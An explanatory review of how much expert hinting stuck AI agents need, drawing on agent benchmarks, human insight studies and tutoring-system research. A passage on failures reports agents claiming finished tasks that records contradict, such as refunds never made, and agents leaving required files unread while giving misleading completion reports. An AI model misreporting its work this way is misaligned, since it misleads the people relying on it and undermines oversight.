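# How Much Expert Hinting It Takes to Unblock a Stuck AI Agent

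## What it means for an agent to be stuck, and what counts as a hint

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that works on a task over many steps. It uses tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or the controls of a video game, and reads the results. Companies and researchers use agents to repair software, run experiments and prove theorems, and a single run can last from minutes to many hours. When an agent gets stuck, a sentence or two from an expert can often get it working again. Experts have little time, so it matters how much help an agent needs and what kind.

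Most agents run on the same simple loop. The model reasons about the task, calls a tool, observes the result and updates its plan, and as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains, this goes on until the agent finishes or hits a limit on turns, time or money. The full record of these steps is the agent's trajectory. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, write it as

*τ* = ((*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), (*r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*r*_T, *a*_T, *o*_T))

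where *r* is the model's written reasoning at a step, *a* is the tool call it made, *o* is what the tool returned, and *T* is the number of steps. A person can read a trajectory while it is still growing. So does the model: the earlier steps usually sit in its input when it decides on the next one, so a bad hour of work can go on influencing the hour after it.

Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, describe an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which the player gathers materials from a landscape of blocks and turns them into tools. The agent's task is to make a stone pickaxe. It has already made a wooden one and now needs stone. It wanders over the surface indefinitely, reporting that it can't find any, even though there is stone under its feet.

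### The signs of an impasse

An agent is stuck, or at an impasse, when it has stopped making progress and is unlikely to resume without new information or a change of approach. An observer can see that progress has stopped but has to predict whether it will resume, and some visible signs are better evidence for that prediction than others.

Repetition is the clearest sign that an agent is stuck. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier one and gets the same observation back, so the step adds no information. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, and gets the same coordinates each time. The definition requires the same observation because, as *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) points out, a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed, as when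 a programmer reruns the same test after every edit.

Exact loops are mostly a weakness of small models. *TIDE* (2026) measured the share of an agent's actions that repeated a cycle it had just completed. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the share was 63.3% for Mistral-7B, an old and small model, and 0.2% or less for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger agents get stuck in less obvious ways. The Minecraft agent never repeats itself exactly, since each stretch of grass is new. Yang and colleagues monitored coding agents for both exact and near repetition. Three identical calls in a row turned up in 34 of 1,080 runs, while the detector for "strategic fixation", a stretch of steps that closely resembles the stretches before it, went off in 570. That detector is crude. A second model, acting as judge, upheld only 1,134 of its 1,841 alarms.

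Timeouts and failed self-correction are better evidence, because they give the agent a chance to recover before anyone calls it stuck. Wang and colleagues count a sub-task as failed when it runs past a set number of steps. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, and it asks for help only after more than three failures in a row. When a task has a running score, such as the number of tests that pass, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also watching for a plateau in that score.

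### Slow agents, and agents that are wrong without noticing

A plateau can also mean that the agent is working slowly. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied long runs on research and software engineering tasks from two benchmarks, and compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same moment. The longer a run had gone without improving, the less likely it was to improve in the next step. Each doubling of the gap since the last improvement multiplied the odds by 0.92 on one benchmark and 0.74 on the other. But the gap had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement. When one run ended early, comparable runs that kept working gained a further 4.8 and 7.2 points out of 100 on the two benchmarks by the deadline.

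Early signs are even weaker. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 records of coding agents at work to try to predict, from the first 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which attempts at a given task would fail. Their predictors did no better than a coin toss. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, though the gains were shrinking. An adviser who steps in at the first lull will often be helping agents that didn't need it.

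An agent is stuck when more time would do little to help it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a case in which the agents began with reasonable hypotheses, but these "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agents discarded each one, according to David Africa, who reported on one of the projects. The researchers suspect that several more weeks would not have changed the direction of the work. They had no way to test this judgement, but an adviser has to make the same one about every stalled run.

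Some agents fail without stalling. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success when an agent reports a finished task but the system's records contradict it, as when a customer-service agent announces a refund that never went through. False successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check the state of things. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents doing review work left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and that for every model most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In Minecraft, such an agent might pick up dirt and report stone. Its trajectory would contain no loop or timeout to prompt anyone to help, so someone would have to check the result before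 knowing to offer a hint.

### Four causes of a block

The simplest cause is a missing fact. At an earlier point in the same Minecraft task, Wang and colleagues' agent plans to find stone, mine it and craft the pickaxe. The plan fails because the agent is using its bare hands, and stone can only be mined with a pickaxe. One sentence stating this requirement fixes the plan, and a game wiki could supply it.

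The agent on the grass has that fact but lacks a strategy. Experienced players look for stone by digging. Wang and colleagues argue that a wiki is less useful here, because someone has to notice that the agent is wandering on the surface before the advice to dig becomes relevant. Extra effort doesn't reliably supply the missing strategy either. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study of agents that train other models, found that when a task required a strategy the agent did not start with, the agent used additional tokens to refine its existing approach and did not make better decisions.

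The model may also have the knowledge but not apply it. In a separate conversation, it may well answer "underground" when asked where stone is found in Minecraft. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, where "knowing" means only that the model states the right thing when asked. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct program for a problem but fail to follow it when asked to work through the problem themselves.

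*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured knowing and doing separately in a task where a model repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. The model first had to write out a standard algorithm for such choices and compute the value the algorithm assigns to each option. Correct values counted as knowing, and picking the option with the highest value counted as doing. The gap between knowing and doing depends heavily on the model. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) looked at tasks that required an outside tool, and compared how often a model judged the need correctly but acted wrongly with how often it did the reverse. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for one large Qwen model and 2.0 points for the variant that reasons before it answers.

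The last cause is fixation on a failed approach. Luchins described a human form of this, the Einstellung effect, in 1942. People who have learned one way of solving a kind of problem keep using it when a better one is available. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) compares this to agents that keep using tools after the tools have stopped working.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested for fixation by giving agents a search task in an invented world and writing ten steps of dead-end searching into the agents' own records. Other agents got ten neutral steps of the same length, to control for the record's length. With the model Qwen3-Next, all agents switched to a productive line of search when there was no earlier record, 87% did after the neutral steps, and 23.5% did after the dead end. Seven of the other eight models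 showed a smaller effect, between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and one showed none. Describing the same work as somebody else's made no detectable difference, so the effect seems to come from the record's content rather than its attribution.

All four causes can produce the same aimless walk over the grass, so telling them apart takes some care. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a simulation of managing a warehouse's stock, separates agents that did not know from agents that knew but did not act by comparing each one with an ideal player who sees only what the agent sees. An adviser in a hurry can ask the agent. If it answers "underground" but keeps walking, it wasn't missing a fact. If a fresh copy of the agent starts digging straight away, the old record is probably the cause. The causes can also overlap, because an agent that searches for a long time without a strategy builds up the kind of history that could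 produce fixation.

### From a question to an instruction

A hint is any message that raises the agent's chance of success without doing the whole task for it. The adviser is the person or other model that writes the hint. The supervisor is the person responsible for the agent's work, and is often also the adviser. Advisers are useful largely because they have privileged information, which is knowledge the agent lacks, such as a reference solution or what they learned from years of playing a game.

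The vocabulary for hints comes from teaching. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) describes hints that range from strategic guidance, through the next step, to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer or final step. Tutors have to decide when to help and when to hold back, a problem researchers call the assistance dilemma, because a student who gets every answer learns little. The dilemma is different for agents, because the supervisor usually wants the task done and does not mind whether the agent learned anything.

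Three kinds of help recur in work on agents. A Socratic prompt is a question that makes the agent examine its own reasoning and adds little or no new content. A conceptual hint names a relevant idea or strategy and leaves the agent to apply it. A direct correction states what is wrong or what to do next, and the most explicit kind is called a bottom-out hint. A message's hint level is how much of the solution it gives away. Here is what the agent on the grass might receive, from the lowest level to the highest. The advice to dig down comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other wordings are illustrations.

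| Help | Message | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Continue." | Nothing |
| Socratic prompt | "Where does stone lie, compared with the ground you are walking on?" | That the place of the search deserves thought |
| Conceptual hint | "In this game, stone forms a layer beneath the soil." | The idea, but not what to do about it |
| Direct correction | "Searching the surface is the mistake. Look below ground." | The error and the way out |
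| Bottom-out hint | "Dig down from where you are until you reach stone, then mine it with the wooden pickaxe." | The whole step |

A message's kind doesn't always match its level. For example, "Have you tried digging down?" is phrased as a question but gives away nearly the whole answer. A message's value also depends on why the agent is stuck. An agent that already knows the fact about soil and stone learns nothing from the conceptual hint, though the reminder may still get it to act. "Dig down" is poor advice for an agent without a pickaxe, because the agent will reach the stone but won't be able to collect it.

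### What would have happened without the hint

Suppose the agent reads the question about where stone lies, and ten minutes later it has its pickaxe. The question may have had nothing to do with it. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs from the same point drift apart, and the agent might have walked into a cave anyway. The comparison that matters is with the retry baseline, the success rate when the agent simply continues or starts again without a hint:

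added success = success rate with the hint − success rate on retry

Runs with and without hints need the same budget of time and steps. Plain retrying can account for much of a hint's apparent benefit. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, gave agents up to six attempts at small computer-control tasks. In one setting, the first attempt failed 157 times. When a language model read the failures and advised on the next attempt, the agent eventually solved 118 of these, or 75%. Plain retrying, with no memory of earlier failures, solved 76. The advice therefore accounted for 42 additional tasks, about 27% of the failures. Three older methods of learning from failure each did worse than plain retrying in at least one of the six settings.

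Other experiments separate the effect of a message's content from the benefit of another attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared real error feedback with a placebo in small code-writing models and found no significant difference at any of three sizes. In the two smaller models, seeing their own failed program lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 points compared with a blind new attempt. In formal theorem proving, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) found that a Qwen model solved 46 problems when told only that its attempt had failed, but 28 when it also got the failed proof with diagnostics. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), on models that write code to control a robot, uses feedback from a different failure as a control. If this mismatched feedback works as well as the real feedback, the content of the real feedback was not what helped. All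 of these experiments used automatic feedback, much of it given to small models. An expert's hint may do far better, but it also has to be tested against another attempt without the hint's content.

An agent can change course after a hint and still be stuck, because the new course may fail too. Yang and colleagues sent their coding agents reminders and advice when a detector fired, and the agents made a real change of course after 61.6% of the valid alarms for strategic fixation. Yet they repaired about as many bugs as they did without help. Three models each tried the same 90 bugs, and of those 270 attempts, between 99 and 105 succeeded with the various kinds of help, compared with 101 with none.

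The baseline should also use the better of the two ways to retry, which are continuing the run and restarting it. Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting a coding agent continue beat restarting it in 216 of the 224 configurations they tried, at lower cost. But *When Agents Slow Down* found that, past a certain point in very long runs, starting fresh sessions gained more than extending existing ones.

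Hints can raise an agent's success rate, but they take the adviser's time. "Dig down" takes two seconds to type, but the adviser first has to read enough of the trajectory to see that the agent is on the surface with a pickaxe in hand. In the best version of Wang and colleagues' system, experts spent 79 seconds on the average hard task, from opening the agent's query to sending their guidance, and success rose from 10% to 82%. This time limits fan-out, the number of agents one supervisor can keep working at once. It is also a central constraint on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems when people lack the time or ability the task requires. An expert who spends ten minutes perfecting one hint could have answered seven other agents at 79 seconds each.

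## What research on stuck people and their tutors found

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier studied how hints help people who are stuck. He hung two strings from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to fasten a weight to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people failed to find this solution, the experimenter bumped into one of the strings so that it swung. Of those who were given this hint, 62% eventually solved the problem that way.

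Maier's experiment doesn't show that the hint worked. Thomas and Lleras (2009) point out that everyone who got stuck received the hint, so Maier had no baseline of people who kept trying without it. Some people also needed to see the string swing several times, and some succeeded only after the experimenter handed them a pair of pliers and told them they needed nothing else. When Landrum ran the missing comparison in 1990, people who saw the string swing did not do significantly better than people who got no hint.

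Thomas and Lleras tested a more unusual hint on 52 students. During exercise breaks from the puzzle, some students swung their arms and others stretched them out to the sides. Within 16 minutes, 85% of the swingers had tied the strings together, compared with 62% of the stretchers. Only three of the 52 students saw any connection between the exercise and the puzzle. In a separate experiment, 72% of students who stood still during the breaks solved it. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but the success rate for swinging was about 13 percentage points higher than for standing still and 23 points higher than for stretching. Some of that 23-point gap probably came from stretching, which may have put people off the solution.

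Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord in front of people, but this didn't help anyone, according to a popular account, *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso*. A twirling weight and a swinging string look like much the same clue to someone who knows the answer, so an adviser who already has the solution is a poor judge of how clear a hint is.

### When the knowledge is already there

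In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) ran a better-controlled test using a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before seeing the puzzle, many participants read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would go off under a large force but not under small groups, so the general splits the army and sends a group down each road, timed so that they all arrive together.

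In one experiment, 8% of people who got no story found the solution to the tumour puzzle, against 76% of people who read a story about a general and were told it might help. To separate the effect of the story from the effect of the advice to use it, Gick and Holyoak had 27 people memorise three stories, including the one about the general, in what looked like a memory test, then gave them all the puzzle. Twelve of them were also told in the instructions that "one of the stories you read before will give you a hint". Eleven of those 12 solved the puzzle, compared with three of the 15 who weren't told this.

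| What people had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| The story, and advice that it might help | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, no pointer | 20% |
| Three memorised stories, and a pointer to them | 92% |
| One memorised story, no pointer | 43% |
| The same people, after a pointer | 76% |

The groups with and without the pointer remembered the story about equally well, but 12 of the 15 people without the pointer reported that using the stories had not occurred to them. According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), if a bare pointer improves performance, the solver had the knowledge but had trouble retrieving it. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the radiation experiments as showing about 10% success unaided, about 30% after a story, and roughly 50 percentage points more after the pointer. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* replicated the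 pointer's advantage.

The hint that made the difference doesn't mention rays, tumours or armies. It is near the bottom of the scale of hint levels, close to a Socratic prompt. An equivalent for the Minecraft agent that wanders over the grass would be "Something you already know about this game will help you find stone." That might be enough if the agent knows where stone lies but doesn't use the knowledge.

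Such a hint can be short because the adviser already knows where to find the solution, as Gick and Holyoak knew that one of the stories contained it. Their hint would have been worthless to someone with no useful story in memory. Even with such a story, about a quarter of the people in the last experiment never solved the puzzle. The story also had to fit the puzzle. When the general split his army for a parade instead of an attack, the success rate fell from 76% to 49%, although the troops moved in the same way.

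Some people drew an analogy between the story and the puzzle that was too general to help them. One participant, who had read a version in which the general finds an unguarded road, concluded only that the general had extra information and that the doctor might need some too. This was true but didn't suggest a way to treat the tumour. A conceptual hint to an agent can fail in the same way, when the agent interprets it too generally to act on.

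A good hint can also narrow the search. People who had read the story of the attack proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions to the tumour puzzle, compared with 2.12 for people who had no story. That is harmless when the hint is right, but people followed a misleading precedent about as readily as a helpful one. In another experiment, people first suggested their own solutions to the general's problem, and 24 of them proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, which wouldn't work, compared with three of the other 21.

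People may not always need the pointer. Gick and Holyoak let some participants struggle with the puzzle before they read the story, and this made them no more likely to use it. But in Christensen and Schunn (2005), participants who left insight problems unsolved and later came across a relevant cue did better than they did after irrelevant tasks, although nobody had told them to use the cue. Taking a break therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Having been stuck can apparently make people readier to notice help, at least on some kinds of problem.

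### Hint sequences in tutoring software

Gick and Holyoak knew what their participants were missing because they had planted it. A tutor usually has to guess, so tutoring software normally starts with a small hint and adds more on request. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (Cody, Maniktala and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence as point, teach and bottom-out. A pointing hint reminds the student of relevant material, a teaching hint describes how to apply it, and the bottom-out hint comes last. In the virtual chemistry laboratory tested in *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?* (Borek, McLaren and colleagues, 2009), a student who asks for help first sees the question "What else do you need to make the solution?" A second request brings a suggestion that a particular chemical might be useful, and a third brings instructions on which flask to click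 on and where to drag it.

Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn (2008), in *Are Self-explaining and Coached Problem Solving More Effective When Done by Pairs*, measured how many hints students requested in Andes, a physics tutor that usually offers three hints for each step. Eleven students working alone requested 2.26 hints per correct entry, including 0.34 bottom-out hints, which give the exact entry to make. Fourteen pairs requested 0.99 hints per correct entry, including 0.10 bottom-out hints. The pairs also took less time between correct entries, 80 seconds compared with 101.

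Hausmann and colleagues expected pairs to use the tutor more responsibly, since clicking for the answer is more embarrassing when someone is watching. But a partner can also supply a missing idea, which doesn't appear in the log as a hint. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, students needed to be given the whole step much less often than they needed some help, and a partner at the same level of knowledge was enough to reduce both needs.

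Other evidence suggests that the early hints in a sequence do little. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (Sales and Pane, 2020) reports a 2012 analysis by Goldin and colleagues, who estimated how asking for a hint affected a student's later performance in the same tutor. The effect varied between students, but on average it was negative for the first two hints on a problem and positive for the final one, which gives away the solution.

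Students tend to ask for hints when they are struggling, so small hints can appear to do harm even when they don't. Goldin, Koedinger and Aleven, in *Hints*, warn that this kind of selection can produce implausible negative effects. Sales and Pane had the same problem with a year of data from an algebra tutor. They analysed 2,108 students who had the tutor, and some of their analyses also included 2,918 who didn't. Two of their methods estimated that asking for hints lowered test scores, while a third suggested that the students who asked most may have gained most from having the tutor. Logs of AI agents will have the same problem unless hints are assigned at random, because supervisors tend to send hints to the runs that are going badly.

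Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024), in *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, looked directly at which hint got people moving. Twelve beginners worked on short data-analysis programs in Python, and a GPT model wrote four hints for each request:

- an orientation hint, which pointed to where the student should focus;
- an instrumental hint, which described the next step in words;
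- a worked example, which showed code for a similar step;
- a bottom-out hint, which gave the exact code for the next step.

The students thought aloud and chose when to move from one level to the next. Of the requests where experts judged the hints appropriate, 59% ended in a correct change after the student saw the worked example. Students needed the bottom-out hint in only five cases. Hints at the first two levels were often true but unhelpful. One student had forgotten how to write a loop, and the hint in words was to write a loop. She agreed that this was exactly where she was stuck, then moved on to the example and used it to fix her code.

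How well a general hint worked also depended on the student. Two students got the same advice to filter the data for females before counting personality types. One reread the question, saw that she had misread it, and added the missing condition. The other read the hint aloud, didn't go back to the question and couldn't find the error. Students could also copy concrete hints without thinking. The second student copied a line from a worked example without reading the comment beside it, which introduced a new bug. With only 12 participants, these are case studies more than measurements, but they show why it's hard to name one best hint level even for a single error.

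The worked examples averaged 12 lines of code, while the bottom-out hints, which give the answer, averaged seven. The worked examples therefore took longer to read, even though they gave away less. An adviser who wants to save words may find that the answer is the shortest message available.

### Fitting the help to the learner

One way to choose a level of help is contingent tutoring, proposed by the psychologist David Wood, in which a tutor gives more help after a learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called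 "disastrous".

Wood's rule is attractive for someone supervising agents because they can apply it without a theory of why the agent is stuck. They only have to see whether the last hint worked. However, each failed hint adds another round of waiting and reading.

*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming tutor by Ueno and Miyazawa that estimated in advance how likely a student was to succeed with each amount of help. Students learned most when the tutor chose help that gave them a 50% chance of success.

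The right size of hint also depends on what the learner already knows. Cody and colleagues compared two kinds of hint in Deep Thought, a tutor in which students build logical proofs. A next-step hint named a statement the student could derive with a single rule, while a "waypoint" named one that was two or three steps away. Most students benefited more from next-step hints, producing quicker, shorter and more accurate proofs in a later test. Students who followed more of their waypoints also did better on time and efficiency, but they may have been the stronger students already. In a later review, Tithi and colleagues conclude that waypoints made learners with more prior knowledge more efficient but slightly increased the mental load on weaker ones.

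Too much detail can also be a burden. Cody and colleagues describe the expertise reversal effect, in which material that helps beginners hinders experts by making them process information they already have. If agents are like students in this way, a stronger model should be able to use hints that point further ahead, and a supervisor could write fewer. This is a guess based on research on people, and only experiments on agents can test it.

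Learners also have to be ready for the help. VanLehn and four colleagues studied recordings of physics tutoring in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (2003). Whatever explanation the tutor gave, students seldom learned anything unless they had reached an impasse, and even then they learned only sometimes. This supports letting people struggle first when the goal is learning, but waiting for them to reach an impasse takes time.

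Maniktala and colleagues tried to step in before that time was wasted. They used records of earlier students' proofs to judge whether each step in the Deep Thought tutor was quick or slow, and whether it led towards a short solution. They treated one quick but inefficient step as a reasonable guess, and two in a row as a sign that the student had lost track and needed help. The tutor then offered hints when a predictor trained on such records predicted that the next step would go badly. Students who got these hints went on to produce shorter proofs in less time than students who could get help only by asking. Earlier unsolicited hints in the same tutor, given without such a prediction, had helped students with little prior knowledge. Among students who knew more, using those hints was associated with slightly worse results, but the association was not significant.

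### How much to hold back

Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. As Maniktala and colleagues describe it, help saves students time and frustration but can weaken their motivation to think on their own.

In several trials, a moderate amount of help worked best. Borek and colleagues randomly assigned chemistry students to three versions of a virtual laboratory, in which they had to mix solutions to reach a target temperature. The first version gave no hints. The second let students request the three-level hints described above and warned them only when they were far off track. The third told students what to do before every step and rejected anything else, even a step on another correct path. The groups did equally well on test questions similar to the practice problem. On questions about the underlying concept, the students with hints on request did best, and their advantage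 was clear among those who started with more knowledge. Borek and colleagues suggest that these students were better at deciding when to use the help.

That trial lost 63 students to technical faults, all from the two groups that used the tutoring software, and only 16 were left in the group with hints on request. The other two groups had 23 and 47. The assignment was random, and Borek and colleagues argue that the losses didn't bias the result, but a group of 16 is weak evidence for a general rule about the right amount of help.

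"Mid-level" also means different things in different trials. In Borek and colleagues' laboratory, students could ask for hints, up to and including the exact step. In three earlier chemistry studies by McLaren, Lim and Koedinger, which Borek and colleagues cite in support, students alternated between worked examples and tutored problems. They learned most efficiently that way, but a worked example gives away a whole solution. An adviser can't turn these results into a position on the scale from "Continue" to "Dig down". *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the learning research centre LearnLab, says more cautiously that the best level of assistance depends on the goal of the instruction and on what the student knows.

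### Asking and telling

Many teachers believe that students learn more from answering questions (Socratic tutoring) than from hearing explanations (didactic tutoring). The results from Wood and Middleton's puzzle and Borek and colleagues' laboratory both lean towards asking. In each, simply showing or dictating the steps did worse than prompting the learner and adding information as needed. But the successful tutors also fitted their help to the learner and were willing to give the step away in the end, so we can't tell from these studies how much the questions themselves contributed.

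VanLehn et al. cite a study of college students learning about the heart, in which students who participated more in the conversation scored higher on the final test. Participation may not have caused the higher scores, since students who understand more also tend to have more to say. VanLehn et al. therefore ran seven physics experiments in which all students covered the same content, some through dialogue with a human or computer tutor and others by studying text. Dialogue was clearly better when beginners studied material written for more advanced students. When the material suited the student's level, dialogue had no reliable advantage over a well-chosen text.

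The pattern suggests that much of the benefit of a conversation comes from finding and filling gaps that a fixed text would leave. If an adviser already knows what is missing, a plain statement may work as well as a series of questions, and it takes fewer turns. Comparing dialogue with text is not quite the same as comparing Socratic with didactic tutoring, though, since a tutor in conversation can explain as well as ask.

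### How learners misuse hints

Tutoring software can offer the right hint and still fail, because students decide how to use it. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes students who click for more help too quickly to have read the early hints, then follow the bottom-out hint, the last one, which tells them what to do. Others guess rapidly until the software marks an answer correct. Researchers call these habits gaming the system, and Hausmann and colleagues give them as a reason to have students work in pairs.

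The opposite habit, not asking for help when it is needed, is also common, and researchers call it help avoidance. Cody and colleagues report that students using Deep Thought in the autumn of 2017 asked for a median of zero hints per problem, although many were having difficulty and the hint button was on the screen. One explanation is that knowing when to ask is itself a skill, and the students who most need help may lack it.

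Even students who do ask for help may choose a less useful kind of hint. In *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave 102 students on a Python course a choice of AI-written hints about planning a solution, fixing a bug or improving finished code. Students rated the planning hints higher than the debugging hints. After reading a planning hint, they spent a median of 14 minutes before submitting an answer or asking again, compared with 7 minutes after a debugging hint. Students who asked for planning hints also tended to get better grades, though this may be because students who plan ahead do better anyway. Yet students asked for debugging hints 411 times and planning hints only 258 times, and on harder questions they asked for more debugging help but no more planning help. The requests show that people under pressure ask about the immediate error, even when the problem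 may be their approach.

Researchers have tried to teach students better habits for using hints, with mixed results. Hausmann and colleagues describe a tutor that coached students on when to use hints. The students complied during the coaching but returned to their old habits when it stopped. Tithi and colleagues report that in later work on the same kind of system, the better habits carried over to new material a month later.

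Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) note that most automatic detectors treat jumping to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, as misuse. They argue that some students who do this may be looking for a worked example to study. The clicks look the same whether or not the student goes on to study the answer.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A hint that speeds up a task without teaching anything can be a success for a supervisor and a failure for a tutor, because a supervisor usually cares about the task and not about what the agent learns. Sales and Pane describe a 1995 experiment in which Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned students to versions of a tutor with and without hints on request. The students with hints finished the lesson faster, but the researchers could detect no effect on what they learned.

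The same difference affects how much a hint should give away. A hint that leaves a 50% chance of success may be ideal practice for a programming student, but an agent with a deadline would need a follow-up half the time. Clicking straight through to the answer is often sensible for an agent, though it is a fault in a student. The trials that measured learning, including those that favoured mid-level help, are therefore weak evidence of which hint would get an agent moving soonest. The experiments on the radiation problem and the study of GPT-written hints are better guides, because they recorded whether people solved the problem they were stuck on.

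Once someone has written a hint sequence into tutoring software, showing a student the first hint takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to start small and let the student ask for more. An expert who writes hints by hand has to give attention to each one. If agents behaved like Xiao and colleagues' beginners, an expert who always started with the most general hint would often send two messages before reaching one that worked. Starting with the worked example or the answer would take less attention overall, even though it gives away more than some agents need.

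Tutoring software can always give a bottom-out hint, which states the answer, because it stores the solution to each problem or can work it out. An expert advising an agent on a research problem may only suspect that some known idea is relevant, and can then offer no more than a pointer or a concept. Such a hint takes little effort to write, and the radiation experiments suggest that it can be enough if the agent already has the knowledge to use it.

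Learning still matters to a supervisor when agents keep getting stuck on the same problem. An agent may start its next task with no memory of the last one, in which case any explanation is lost unless someone saves it. The hint "dig down" solves one search for stone, but a supervisor who has typed it thirty times would do better to write out the reason once, where every new agent will read it.

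## How to measure a hint, and how success rises with its size

Researchers have measured the size of a hint in four ways: the number of hints, the adviser's time, the share of the solution revealed, and the information in the adviser's choices, counted in bits. Which of two hints is bigger can depend on the measure, so the amount of help an agent needs also depends partly on the measure. For example, the advice "dig down" is two words and counts as one hint, but it reveals nearly the whole step that the Minecraft agent is missing.

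### Hints, seconds and shares of a solution

The number of hints is the easiest measure to record. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) had language models play both student and tutor. The student, a small model named Mistral-7B, tried 250 school maths problems in each of 11 languages. When it got one wrong, a larger model that could see the correct answer wrote a hint and the student tried again, up to five times. The student needed about two hints on average in most languages, and about one in German. Accuracy rose most in Swahili, to more than 70% above its starting level. Hints did not improve accuracy in Telugu, which Mistral-7B handles badly.

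Tonga and colleagues tried 352 settings but never gave the student a second attempt without a hint, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from retrying alone.

Counting hints also gives every hint equal weight. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), people answering science questions marked only 306 of 1,149 hints (about 27%) as informative. Someone who received four hints before succeeding may have needed only one informative hint.

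The time an adviser spends, such as the 79 seconds per hard task in Minecraft, is a poor measure of what the agent was missing because it depends on how fast the adviser reads and how long the trajectory is.

One way to measure a hint is by the share of a written solution it reveals. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the written reasoning of one small model to help a related model that doesn't reason at length. It cut the reasoning into "episodes" at phrases such as "let me verify", and showed the second model the first episode, then the first two, and so on. The smallest number of episodes that produced a correct answer is called the minimum effective hint. On competition maths, between 36% and 50% of problems needed no hint. On average, the model could succeed with 27.5% of the episodes, which made up only 11.9% of the tokens, so the measured size of a hint depends on which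 unit is counted.

More help wasn't reliably better. On only 25–32% of problems, the second model kept succeeding as it saw more of the reasoning. On the rest, it might succeed with five episodes and fail with six. Fan and colleagues suggest that the extra episodes can be distracting. Chance could also produce some of this pattern, since a model that solves a problem half the time will have mixed results whatever it reads. Chance affects the minimum too, because each new length gives the model another opportunity to succeed by luck.

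### The price of an expert's choice

Measuring hints in bits comes from a different problem in safety research, estimating how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task that it almost never completes alone. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand runs, researchers need about a thousand runs to see one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed having an expert steer the agent to success, then estimating its chance of succeeding alone from how much steering it took.

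Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined this method, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent's model writes *N* possible next steps, and the researchers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Picking the option at rank *i* costs

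log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit of steering halves the estimated chance that the agent would have made the same choice alone. For a pick at rank *i*, the estimate is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20 for the first four ranks. Over an endless list, these chances would add up to 1, as probabilities should.

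Suppose a task takes three steps and the expert picks the options at ranks 1, 4 and 2. The costs add up and the chances multiply:

| Step | Rank picked | Cost in bits | Implied chance of the same choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | log₂ 2 = 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 | 1/20 |
| 3 | 2 | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 | 1/6 |
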